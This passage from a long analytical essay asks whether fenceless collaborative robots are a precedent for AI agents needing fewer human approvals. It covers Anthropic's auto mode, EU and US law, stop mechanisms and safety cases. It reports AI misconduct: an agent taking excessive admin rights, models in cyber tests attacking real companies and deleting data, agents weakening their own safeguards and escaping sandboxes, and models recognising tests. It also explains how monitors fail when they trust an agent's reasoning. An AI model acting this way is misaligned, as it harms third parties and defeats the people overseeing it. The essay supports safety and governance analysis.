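A successful task can also include a harmful step. Anthropic describes asking Claude to set up read-only access to billing data. Claude chose a role that would have given full administrative control of the account, and auto mode blocked it. That role would also have let the user read the billing data, so a measure of task success might have counted it as a success. In another case, an upload to an internal drive failed, and Claude tried to publish the report on a public website instead.

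The amount of work agents do makes it harder to check. In October, OpenAI's agents ran for an average of 5.7 eight-hour workdays per researcher per day, according to The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026). A researcher who did nothing else would have to review nearly six hours of agent work every hour. Software therefore has to do much of the monitoring, and it can fail too. EconoTimes reports that OpenAI said two of its internal coding agents had weakened safeguards meant to flag problematic AI behaviour.

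To judge whether fewer approvals are safe, a company would need to know how many harmful actions occur per hour of agent work, how serious they are and how many it could undo. Anthropic's study of flagged sessions comes closest to providing this information, but its percentages can't be converted into an hourly rate.

### Four security tests that reached real systems

The clearest cases of harm came from tests that ran without human approvals. Before releasing a model, companies test how well it can break into computers by giving it a practice target and a hidden piece of information to retrieve. On 30 July 2026 Anthropic disclosed that a review of 141,006 test runs had found three incidents in which models entered the systems of real organisations. In September it added a fourth in *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents*, which examined why the models had behaved this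 way.

| Model | What it did | Anthropic's assessment |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | Published a malicious software package that 15 outside systems installed, and then entered a security company's database | The most worrying case, because the model ignored strong evidence that its surroundings were real |
| Internal research model | Broke into outside accounts, but stopped when it recognised that they were real | It had misread earlier evidence, and its decision to stop may have been luck |
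| Claude Opus 4.7 | Attacked a real company that shared a name with the fictional target, copied user data and deleted records | It recognised the company as real but assumed that it was part of the exercise |
| Early version of Claude Opus 4.6 | Broke into outside systems after failing to abort its task | Apparently no more severe than the others, on a preliminary assessment |

The immediate cause each time was a mistake in the set-up of tests that an outside partner had built. The instructions told the models that they had no internet access, but the mistake had left the connection open. None of the instructions specified which systems were off limits. Anthropic had also deliberately removed the safeguards that normally stop its models from helping with cyberattacks, as is standard in these tests. Anthropic admits in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) that it had largely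 relied on a single layer of defence, the configuration of the test environment.

In July, Anthropic described the incidents as closer to operational failures, because the models' written reasoning repeatedly called the internet a simulation. By September, it had concluded that it should not have relied on what Claude said it believed. When researchers reran Mythos 5 from points in the original record with clearer evidence that the internet was real, the model acknowledged possible harm more often but mostly carried on. It stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous.

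Anthropic now attributes the behaviour to biased reasoning and recklessness as well as the configuration error. Biased reasoning means that a model interprets evidence in whatever way lets it continue, and recklessness means that it is willing to cause harm to finish a narrow task. The company found no attempt to hide anything and no goal beyond the assigned exercise. It considers such behaviour unlikely in ordinary use, where nobody has told the model to carry out an attack.

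Anthropic later checked which of its safeguards would have caught the three incidents it had studied in depth. Its new live monitors caught them reliably, and auto mode would have blocked two. But a monitor that read the models' reasoning afterwards missed the Mythos 5 case, because the reasoning led it to classify the environment as simulated. Logs are therefore poor evidence of what an agent did if the monitor relies on the agent's own account.

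Anthropic paused its outside security tests and resumed them under new rules:

- Testers verify that the sandbox is closed before each evaluation.
- They confirm that the task is solvable, since a model with an impossible task tends to look for a way around it.
- They specify which systems are in scope, and write "You should not access the internet" instead of telling the model that it has no access.
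- A monitor watches each run, ends it if the model goes out of bounds and alerts a person.

Most of these measures contain the model instead of correcting its behaviour, which is sensible because the correction is incomplete. In a simulated repeat of the Mythos 5 scenario, that model took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, and two newer models did so about 30% of the time. METR, an independent AI evaluator, is to investigate the incidents with access to Anthropic's records and staff.

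Closed sandboxes can also fail. Anthropic began its search after OpenAI disclosed that its models had escaped a sealed sandbox during a test by using an unknown vulnerability. OpenAI temporarily shut down the service that ran its training environments on 20 July, and paused one form of training on its latest models for two weeks. In November, California sued OpenAI over what the state's attorney general described as at least 80 escapes from test environments, according to EconoTimes.

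These runs show what can happen when an agent works unattended for many hours and the one remaining safeguard fails. Each of Anthropic's seven runs involved about 10 to 34 hours of active work. All the runs were tests or internal research, so they don't show that ordinary users come to harm when they approve fewer actions.

### What the law requires

The most specific legal rule on human oversight is Article 14 of the EU's AI Act, which applies to systems the Act classes as high-risk. The provider must design such a system so that the people overseeing it can understand its limits, notice when it malfunctions, stay aware of their own tendency to trust it too much, disregard or reverse its output, and stop it. The oversight measures must match the system's risks, autonomy and setting. Article 14 doesn't generally require a person to approve each action, but for certain biometric identifications,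 two people must confirm a match before anyone acts on it.

These obligations were due to apply from August 2026, but the Digital Omnibus of July 2026 postponed them to 2 December 2027 for the uses the Act lists, such as recruitment and credit scoring, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products. A general coding agent is not high-risk just because it runs commands on its own. An agent that ranked job applicants probably would be, and its provider could not satisfy Article 14 by adding only an approval button that people press without looking 97% of the time.

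The United States has no comparable federal law. *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight* (Stanton, 2026) describes legislation as largely stalled, though this could change when Democrats take control of both houses of Congress in January 2027. One proposal, the SAFE AI Act, is a discussion draft with one Republican backer. According to Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (December 2026), it would place government evaluators inside AI companies and let the government block dangerous models and limit how fast capabilities grow. It would also make developers liable for their models' unintended actions against third parties, like those in the four incidents. Most of its measures would take effect after 18 months.

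In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, published on 30 November (Amodei (2026)), Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposes mandatory risk assessments, testing by outsiders, evaluators inside the companies, and government power to block risky training. He opposes a general pause but proposes waiting perhaps 60 to 90 days before a much stronger model helps to build the next one, so that people have time to examine it first. These proposals would increase oversight of developers, but they don't address how many actions a user should approve, even as the developers' products require fewer approvals.

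*Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI* (Terry, 2026) reports that the plan was received coolly outside Anthropic. According to *AI leaders beg* (Axios, December 2026), David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, called it "regulatory capture", meaning rules that serve the companies they are supposed to restrain. However, OpenAI's chief scientist had also called for some form of mandatory rules in September, along with a voluntary slowdown (Kahn, 2026, *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work*).

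### Completing a task or governing a society

AI leaders also disagreed publicly about how much decision-making power people should ever hand over to AI. On 25 November, Axios reported in *Scoop: AI leaders clash over surrendering human free will* that some Anthropic employees think humanity will, and in many cases should, give decision-making power to superintelligent AI. It also cited earlier remarks by Amodei about turning life-critical decisions over to AI. Without naming Anthropic, Alexandr Wang, Meta's AI chief, and Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, both supported keeping humans in charge. Anthropic replied that it trains Claude not to undermine human oversight.

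Amodei called it "absurd" to suggest that he favours surrendering human free will, Newsweek reported in *Anthropic CEO warns against handing human control over to AI* (November 2026). He said AI should remain subject to democratic processes, and distinguished an AI that governs society from one that completes a task, such as driving a car. Axios stood by its report.

Under that distinction, a person can let an AI make life-critical driving decisions and still object to it deciding how roads should be regulated. The people who set the task keep the right to choose its purpose and to end the task. Auto mode falls on the task side because the user still decides what Claude should work on and can stop it.

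It is harder to decide which of an agent's choices need human approval when the task is long and its goal is loosely defined. An agent that monitors the training of a new model, or repairs the software that monitors other agents, is completing a task, but its choices also affect how much people can control later. Wang, Altman and Amodei could all agree that humans should stay in charge and still disagree about which of those choices a person has to approve.

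## Whether the robot case is a precedent for less human oversight of AI

A company that wants people to approve fewer of an agent's actions can point to what happened on the factory floor. The argument has four steps:

1. For decades, safety rules treated a fence as necessary to protect people from industrial robots.
2. Standards bodies let employers remove it after they had specified and tested a substitute.
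3. Human approval of an AI agent's actions is the same kind of safeguard.
4. Companies may therefore ask for fewer approvals once they have comparable evidence for a substitute.

Nobody seems to have argued in print that the robot case is a precedent for less human oversight of AI, so the comparison here is new. The nearest published passage is in Brown's *Human-in-the-Loop Is Non-Negotiable* (2026), which cites cobots at Boeing and BMW as a good example of boundaries between people and machines, but draws the opposite lesson and calls human oversight "immutable" for safety-critical systems. Fuqua's *What a Radioactive Robot Arm Has Taught Me About Agentic AI* compares agents with industrial robots but doesn't discuss fences. Fuqua, who worked on a robot arm for nuclear emergencies in 1988, thinks robots became dependable once factories had standardised their processes and maintenance.

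### The case for the precedent

The argument doesn't depend on agents being as harmless as cobots. Its best support is the order of preference in ISO 12100, which puts measures that depend on somebody's alertness last. A permission prompt is such a measure, because it blocks a dangerous command only if the user reads, understands and refuses it. In Anthropic's experiment, paid testers approved 86% of the dangerous commands. Brown gives the example of an Uber test car that killed a pedestrian in Arizona in 2018 while the safety driver, who was supposed to step in, was watching a video on a phone.

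According to Data & Society's *The Oversight Fallacy* (2026), people need to know what an agent can and can't do, see its actions, control its behaviour and have time to intervene if they are to oversee it effectively. The report concludes that current approaches often treat users as the safety mechanism without giving them the authority or resources for the job. A well-designed fenceless cell relies much less on the worker at the bench, who can be distracted and should at worst get a bump. If a company can protect people from an agent's mistakes in a similar way, insisting on the prompts would preserve a weak safeguard and might delay a better one.

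### What corresponds to the fence

The argument is weakest at its third step. A fence keeps people away from a hazard without requiring anyone to judge anything. Its nearest counterpart in AI is the sandbox, while human oversight is closer to the controls that let a person hold or stop the robot arm.

| Robot safeguard | How it protects people | Nearest counterpart for an agent | In fenceless cells |
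|---|---|---|---|
| Fence with an interlocked gate | Keeps people and the arm apart | Sandbox | Optional |
| Enabling device | The arm moves only while a person holds the switch | Approval of each action | Kept for teaching, though the weakest arms may do without it |
| Emergency stop | A person halts the arm | Interrupting the agent | Kept |
| Limits on speed and force | Make a contact tolerable | Limits on what the agent has permission to do | Can replace the fence |
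| Scanner | Stops the arm before contact | Classifier that blocks dangerous actions | Can replace the fence |

Fenceless cells kept the stop button, so they are no precedent for giving up the power to stop an AI agent. They aren't a direct precedent for dropping approvals either, because nobody ever approved each movement of a robot in production. Once an engineer had checked the program, the arm repeated it without further approval. The enabling device was for people who taught or tested the arm from inside the fence.

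An agent that works without approval prompts in a closed sandbox is therefore much like an ordinary fenced robot, an arrangement with precedent from long before cobots. An agent that works without approval prompts on a company's live systems has neither a fence nor an enabling switch. Its precedent is the fenceless cell, where the integrator first had to limit the arm or make it stop in time. Auto mode can run with or without a sandbox, so the product name doesn't determine which precedent applies.

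Containing an agent in a sandbox is also harder than fencing off a robot arm. The arm is bolted to the floor and doesn't look for a gap, whereas an agent that meets an obstacle may try another route. In the incidents described in Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), the sandbox was already open by mistake and the models went through. In a separate incident at the British government's AI Security Institute (AISI), agents under test acted against real people. AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) reports that the institute paused its riskiest cyber tests and resumed most of its testing only after restoring separation with tighter internet access and adding live monitoring.

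### A stop that holds

Keeping the stop button is useful only if it works. A robot's emergency stop must meet a required performance level, and OSHA's 1987 guidelines already covered restarting. The rules for AI are much less developed. In *The Law of Stop*, Perez (2026) examined forty AI governance instruments from the United States, Europe, China, South Korea and Vietnam. Only seven contained binding requirements for stopping a system, and none fully covered when the system may restart.

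Perez also had two language models independently classify about 1,400 incidents of AI harm. In roughly 80% of the 1,213 he retained, nobody had stopped the system. Where a stop was possible but absent, cases involving agents mostly lacked the technical means, while cases of economic and informational harm mostly lacked the legal authority. These are language models' classifications of reported incidents, so they don't give the rate for AI use in general.

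Some technical means of oversight are also unreliable. *Stop Means Stop* (Khan, 2026) tested six widely used frameworks for building AI agents. Five could pause for approval before an action, but the pause did not hold back other actions in the same step.

*The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) recommends that shutdown mechanisms work outside the agent's reasoning loop, so that the agent can't tamper with them. It also makes whoever controls the computing environment responsible for reversing the agent's effects where necessary. Halting alone may not be enough. In the 1984 Michigan death, the robot had stalled but was still pressing on the operator's chest. Similarly, stopping an agent after it has deleted records doesn't restore them.

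Even a reliable stop button only helps if someone presses it. Perez describes a man who fell on an escalator in Massachusetts in February 2026 and became trapped at the bottom. Riders passed him for more than twenty minutes before a transit employee stopped the escalator, and he died ten days later. Someone who leaves an AI agent running overnight also has a stop button, but won't be there to press it.

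### Whether the substitute came first

The first step of the argument is broadly right, although Japan accepted ropes and watchmen in place of fences as early as 1983. Standards bodies later made the fence optional for particular uses, but they always required some form of protection.

The second step is inconsistent with the dates. ISO allowed people to share a robot's workspace ten years before it published limits based on pain, and seventeen years before it published a method for measuring contacts.

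The robot case is a precedent for acting on incomplete evidence only where the worst plausible mistake is small. Robot makers could accept some errors because the arms were mostly light and slow, so a contact limit set too high would probably have caused only pain or a bruise. A wrong guess about what an AI agent will do with administrator rights could destroy a company's database. Someone who favours fewer approvals could say that AI companies shouldn't have to meet a higher standard than robot makers did, but the possible harm can be greater.

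The evidence for auto mode is better than the evidence for cobots in one respect. Anthropic tested the old safeguard and the new one, a classifier, on the same dangerous commands, and the classifier caught far more of them. None of the research on contact limits compared a fence with force limiting in this way. But the robot evidence is more independent, since accident insurers funded the main German measurements, while Anthropic tested its own product.

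### Newtons against "very unlikely"

An integrator can measure the force a robot arm exerts in newtons. The limit on that force may be wrong, as the dispute over the Mainz pressures shows, but other researchers could repeat the measurements behind it and publish a different number.

*From bits to atoms* (2026), a survey of safety in robots controlled by AI, describes how safety methods have changed, from hazard analysis and redundancy for industrial robots, to force and pressure limits for cobots, to value alignment, monitoring and safety cases for AI that controls a body. Of these methods, only the force and pressure limits for cobots are set in physical units.

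Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) illustrates what AI developers have instead of measurable limits. It argues that the company's models are unlikely to cause catastrophic harm through misalignment, meaning behaviour at odds with what their developers intended. It calls severe misalignment throughout a model's behaviour, undetected by the company, "very unlikely", and says catastrophic harm from it is "somewhat likely to be mitigated". These judgements may be sound, but a reader can't check them the way a tester can check whether a robot stays within a 140 N limit.

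It is also unclear which harms to measure. Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026), in *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, cite a definition of catastrophe that AI researchers use, which starts at billions of dollars in damage or thousands of deaths. They ask whether a badly specified goal becomes a hazard only at that level of damage. ISO made a similar choice between pain onset and injury, but those are points on one scale.

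The harm an AI agent could do is easier to measure when its job is narrow. If an agent handles refunds, the company can cap each refund and the daily total, so it knows the largest possible loss before the agent starts. It can also cap the number of files changed, messages sent or records deleted. There are no agreed limits for these quantities, so each company would have to justify its own, as robot integrators did before 2016.

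### Taking power away or watching it

The refund cap resembles force limiting, because it holds even if the agent's decisions are wrong. Read-only access to a database works the same way. Auto mode's classifier is more like a scanner beside a fast robot, because the agent keeps its full power and the classifier has to recognise a dangerous action in time.

The robot rules set strict requirements for such a monitor, as FreeMove's long certification showed. Under the EU's Machinery Regulation, a classifier with learned behaviour that protects people in a robot cell could also need an outside assessment. But nobody outside the company has to assess the classifier that controls whether a general coding agent can delete a database.

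Limits reduce what a robot or an AI agent can do. A force-limited arm is slow, and an agent with read-only access to the billing system can find an error but can't correct it. The companies that gain most from dropping approvals are probably those that want agents with wide permissions, and the precedent that applies to them is the stricter one, the monitored robot.

### Safety functions outside the program

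A fault in a robot's task program should not disable the robot's safety functions. A supplier interviewed in Automation World's *More Skilled, More Ubiquitous & More Safe* says functional safety operates independently of the layers that plan and control movement, and intervenes when conditions become unsafe. *Vision-Language-Action Safety* (2026), a survey of AI models that turn images and instructions into robot movements, says the key question for factories is whether safety-certified control layers can constrain such models.

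For software agents, a sandbox that the operating system enforces and permissions that they can't change both come close to this separation. An instruction in the prompt doesn't, because the agent has to interpret and follow it. A classifier is in between, since it runs as a separate check but can misjudge an action, as the agent can.

An agent may also have access to the software that contains its own safeguards. A robot's welding program doesn't edit the safety controller, but two of OpenAI's coding agents weakened safeguards. Robot makers protect safety settings with passwords and checksums mainly because people might change them. With agents, the same protection has to work against the agent itself.

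### One permission for many uses

Under the 2025 edition of ISO 10218, safety is assessed for each application, including the tool, the workpiece, the intended use and the task program, as Nelson Shea explains. According to *Physical AI* (2026), another survey, this means that for robots that use learned control, evidence about single components is useful, but somebody has to assess the whole system under its operating conditions. The survey also states that success at the task doesn't establish safety.

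Anthropic made auto mode the default for whole categories of customer, which is more like approving a robot arm than approving the finished cell it will be used in. It couldn't easily approve each setup separately, because it doesn't know what each customer will connect to the agent. Arm makers have the same problem, so the robot rules make the integrator responsible for the finished cell. A developer who gives a coding agent access to a company's servers is doing an integrator's work but usually doesn't have an integrator's duties.

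*Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* suggests a partial remedy, third-party certificates that would describe how an agent behaves and how much autonomy it has. It treats autonomy as a choice separate from capability, since even a very capable agent can be set to consult its user before every action. The certificates would still not describe the customer's set-up. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) makes a similar point about the AI companies themselves, where many risks depend as much on procedures and controls as on the model.

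### Ten months instead of fourteen years

ISO first allowed people and robots to share a workspace fourteen years after the 1992 edition of its robot safety standard. Anthropic made auto mode the default for many users ten months after it offered a sandbox as a partial replacement for permission prompts.

The short interval matters less than the continuing changes to the agent itself. An integrator who measures a robot arm in spring can expect it to be the same in autumn, but an AI company may have replaced its model by then. Testers measure a robot cell again when its program changes. The Institute for Security and Technology's *What Anthropic's Mythos Preview Tells Us About AI Loss of Control Risk* recommends something similar for AI, with control relying less on tests before release and more on staged deployment, live data, incident handling and repeated authorisation.

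AI companies can reply that they also gather evidence faster. The Mainz team needed about three years to measure 100 volunteers, but a company can run a new model through thousands of recorded tasks in days. That is a good reply if the company repeats the tests for each model and waits for the results before it changes the default.

Agents could have much better incident records than robots. Injury records for force-limited arms barely exist, but an agent's actions leave logs, and a company can count the hours the agent works. After finding its fourth security incident, Anthropic scanned about 481 million records of tests and training runs. Software picked out 9.2 million for Claude to review, and the search found no other case as severe. An earlier, narrower search had missed the set of records that contained the fourth incident. A company's incident count therefore depends on how well it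 searches, and outsiders usually can't repeat the search.

### A test that the model may recognise

A robot arm does not hit a measuring instrument more gently because it is being tested. The reading may still be wrong for other reasons, such as a stiff mounting or a badly chosen spot.

AI models often consider whether they are being tested. In one pre-release test, Claude Mythos 5.2 did so in 96% of runs, according to AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026). In other research, AISI found that every model it tested could reliably tell AISI's test scenarios from real use when asked. If a model behaves better when it suspects a test, the results will make it look safer than it is.

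A model can consider that it might be in a test without acting on that possibility. Anthropic tried to measure the difference by examining signals inside the model during automated audits. Those signals linked the model's belief that it was in a test to a concrete choice in 43% of the records for Mythos 5.2, up from 36% for Opus 5.5. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (2026), a LessWrong post by the user cheema, objects that the company gives little or no estimate of the direction or size of the effect on the model's behaviour.

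A test that looks artificial might also make a model seem worse than it would be in ordinary use. In Anthropic's security incidents, the models were more reckless because they treated real systems as part of a simulation. Either way, the company can't simply apply the test result to real use, as an integrator does with a force reading.

A company can reasonably respond in two ways. It can observe real sessions, as Anthropic did with those its safety systems had flagged, but it then learns about harm after it has happened. It can also test the limits on what the agent can do, instead of how it behaves. Whether a set of credentials permits deletion doesn't depend on how the model interprets its situation, so permission limits are the closest equivalent to a contact test and the part of the robot method that transfers best.

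### Safety cases

Where no standard sets a limit, a developer has to argue for one. Engineers call this a safety case, meaning a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use in a particular setting. Feakins and colleagues trace the formal introduction of safety cases to the British nuclear industry in 1965. Anthropic and Google DeepMind have included them in their safety frameworks, and AISI made them a research topic in 2024.

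An integrator's technical file serves part of the purpose of a safety case for an AI agent, since it lists the hazards, the measures against them and the test results. But the integrator can take the contact limits from ISO, while the author of the safety case also has to justify the limit.

Feakins and colleagues, who work on safety assurance at the University of York, examined how AI researchers justify borrowing safety cases from other industries. The researchers argue that developers should use safety cases for AI because safety-critical industries have used them and have techniques that would work for AI. Feakins and colleagues add that the experience of those industries supports this conclusion only if someone actually carries the techniques over. Likewise, a company can't rely on the history of fenceless robot cells as a precedent if it leaves out the risk assessment, the tested limits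 and the retesting after changes.

They think much of the AI work fails their condition because the case for releasing a finished model is mostly that testers found no serious problem. They point out that an aircraft engine is safe because of engineering decisions made throughout its development, and that tests such as firing birds at it are only one part of the argument. They want work on a safety case to begin with the design and continue until the system is retired. Otherwise the safety case can become "paper safety", a document used to approve what the company had already decided to do.

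Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, objects to safety cases for a related reason. He thinks developers should concentrate on collecting evidence, because writing a case harms their reasoning. The robot files suggest both concerns are justified, because a file can look complete and still omit a hazard.

### Where the comparison holds best

Fuqua describes a bank that receives hundreds of client requests by email each day. An agent could read each message, send it to the right team, open a case and flag anything unusual for a person to review. The job is narrow, and staff can catch most errors before they spread.

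A safety case for dropping approvals there would resemble an integrator's file. The main hazard might be that the agent treats an urgent payment instruction as routine. The bank could let the agent sort messages but not move money, compare its errors with staff errors over several weeks, and repeat the comparison whenever the model changes. As with a cobot's movements, nobody would need to approve each message.

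Much agent work may be of this kind, since few of the actions in Anthropic's study appeared irreversible. But a reversible mistake can still do a lot of damage if the agent repeats it thousands of times before anyone checks.

A worker at a bench can see the robot arm, step back and press the stop button, but a client of the bank whose payment instruction is waiting in the wrong queue may not know that an agent handled it. Robot rules protect workers partly because employers choose the machines and workers can be hurt by them, and that reason applies at least as strongly to people outside the company.

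Critics of fewer approvals can make Brown's stronger claim that human oversight of safety-critical systems isn't negotiable. Robot cells without fences are evidence against that claim if oversight means a person approving every action, but they are consistent with it if oversight means that someone has assessed how the robot will be used and can stop it. For less risky tasks, Brown accepts a weaker form of oversight, in which the AI acts by itself while a person monitors it and can override it.

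Cobots are not a precedent for less human oversight of AI agents with wide permissions and loosely defined goals, and least of all for an agent that maintains the software used to monitor other agents. The Machinery Regulation does not allow a learning machine to loosen its own safety limits.
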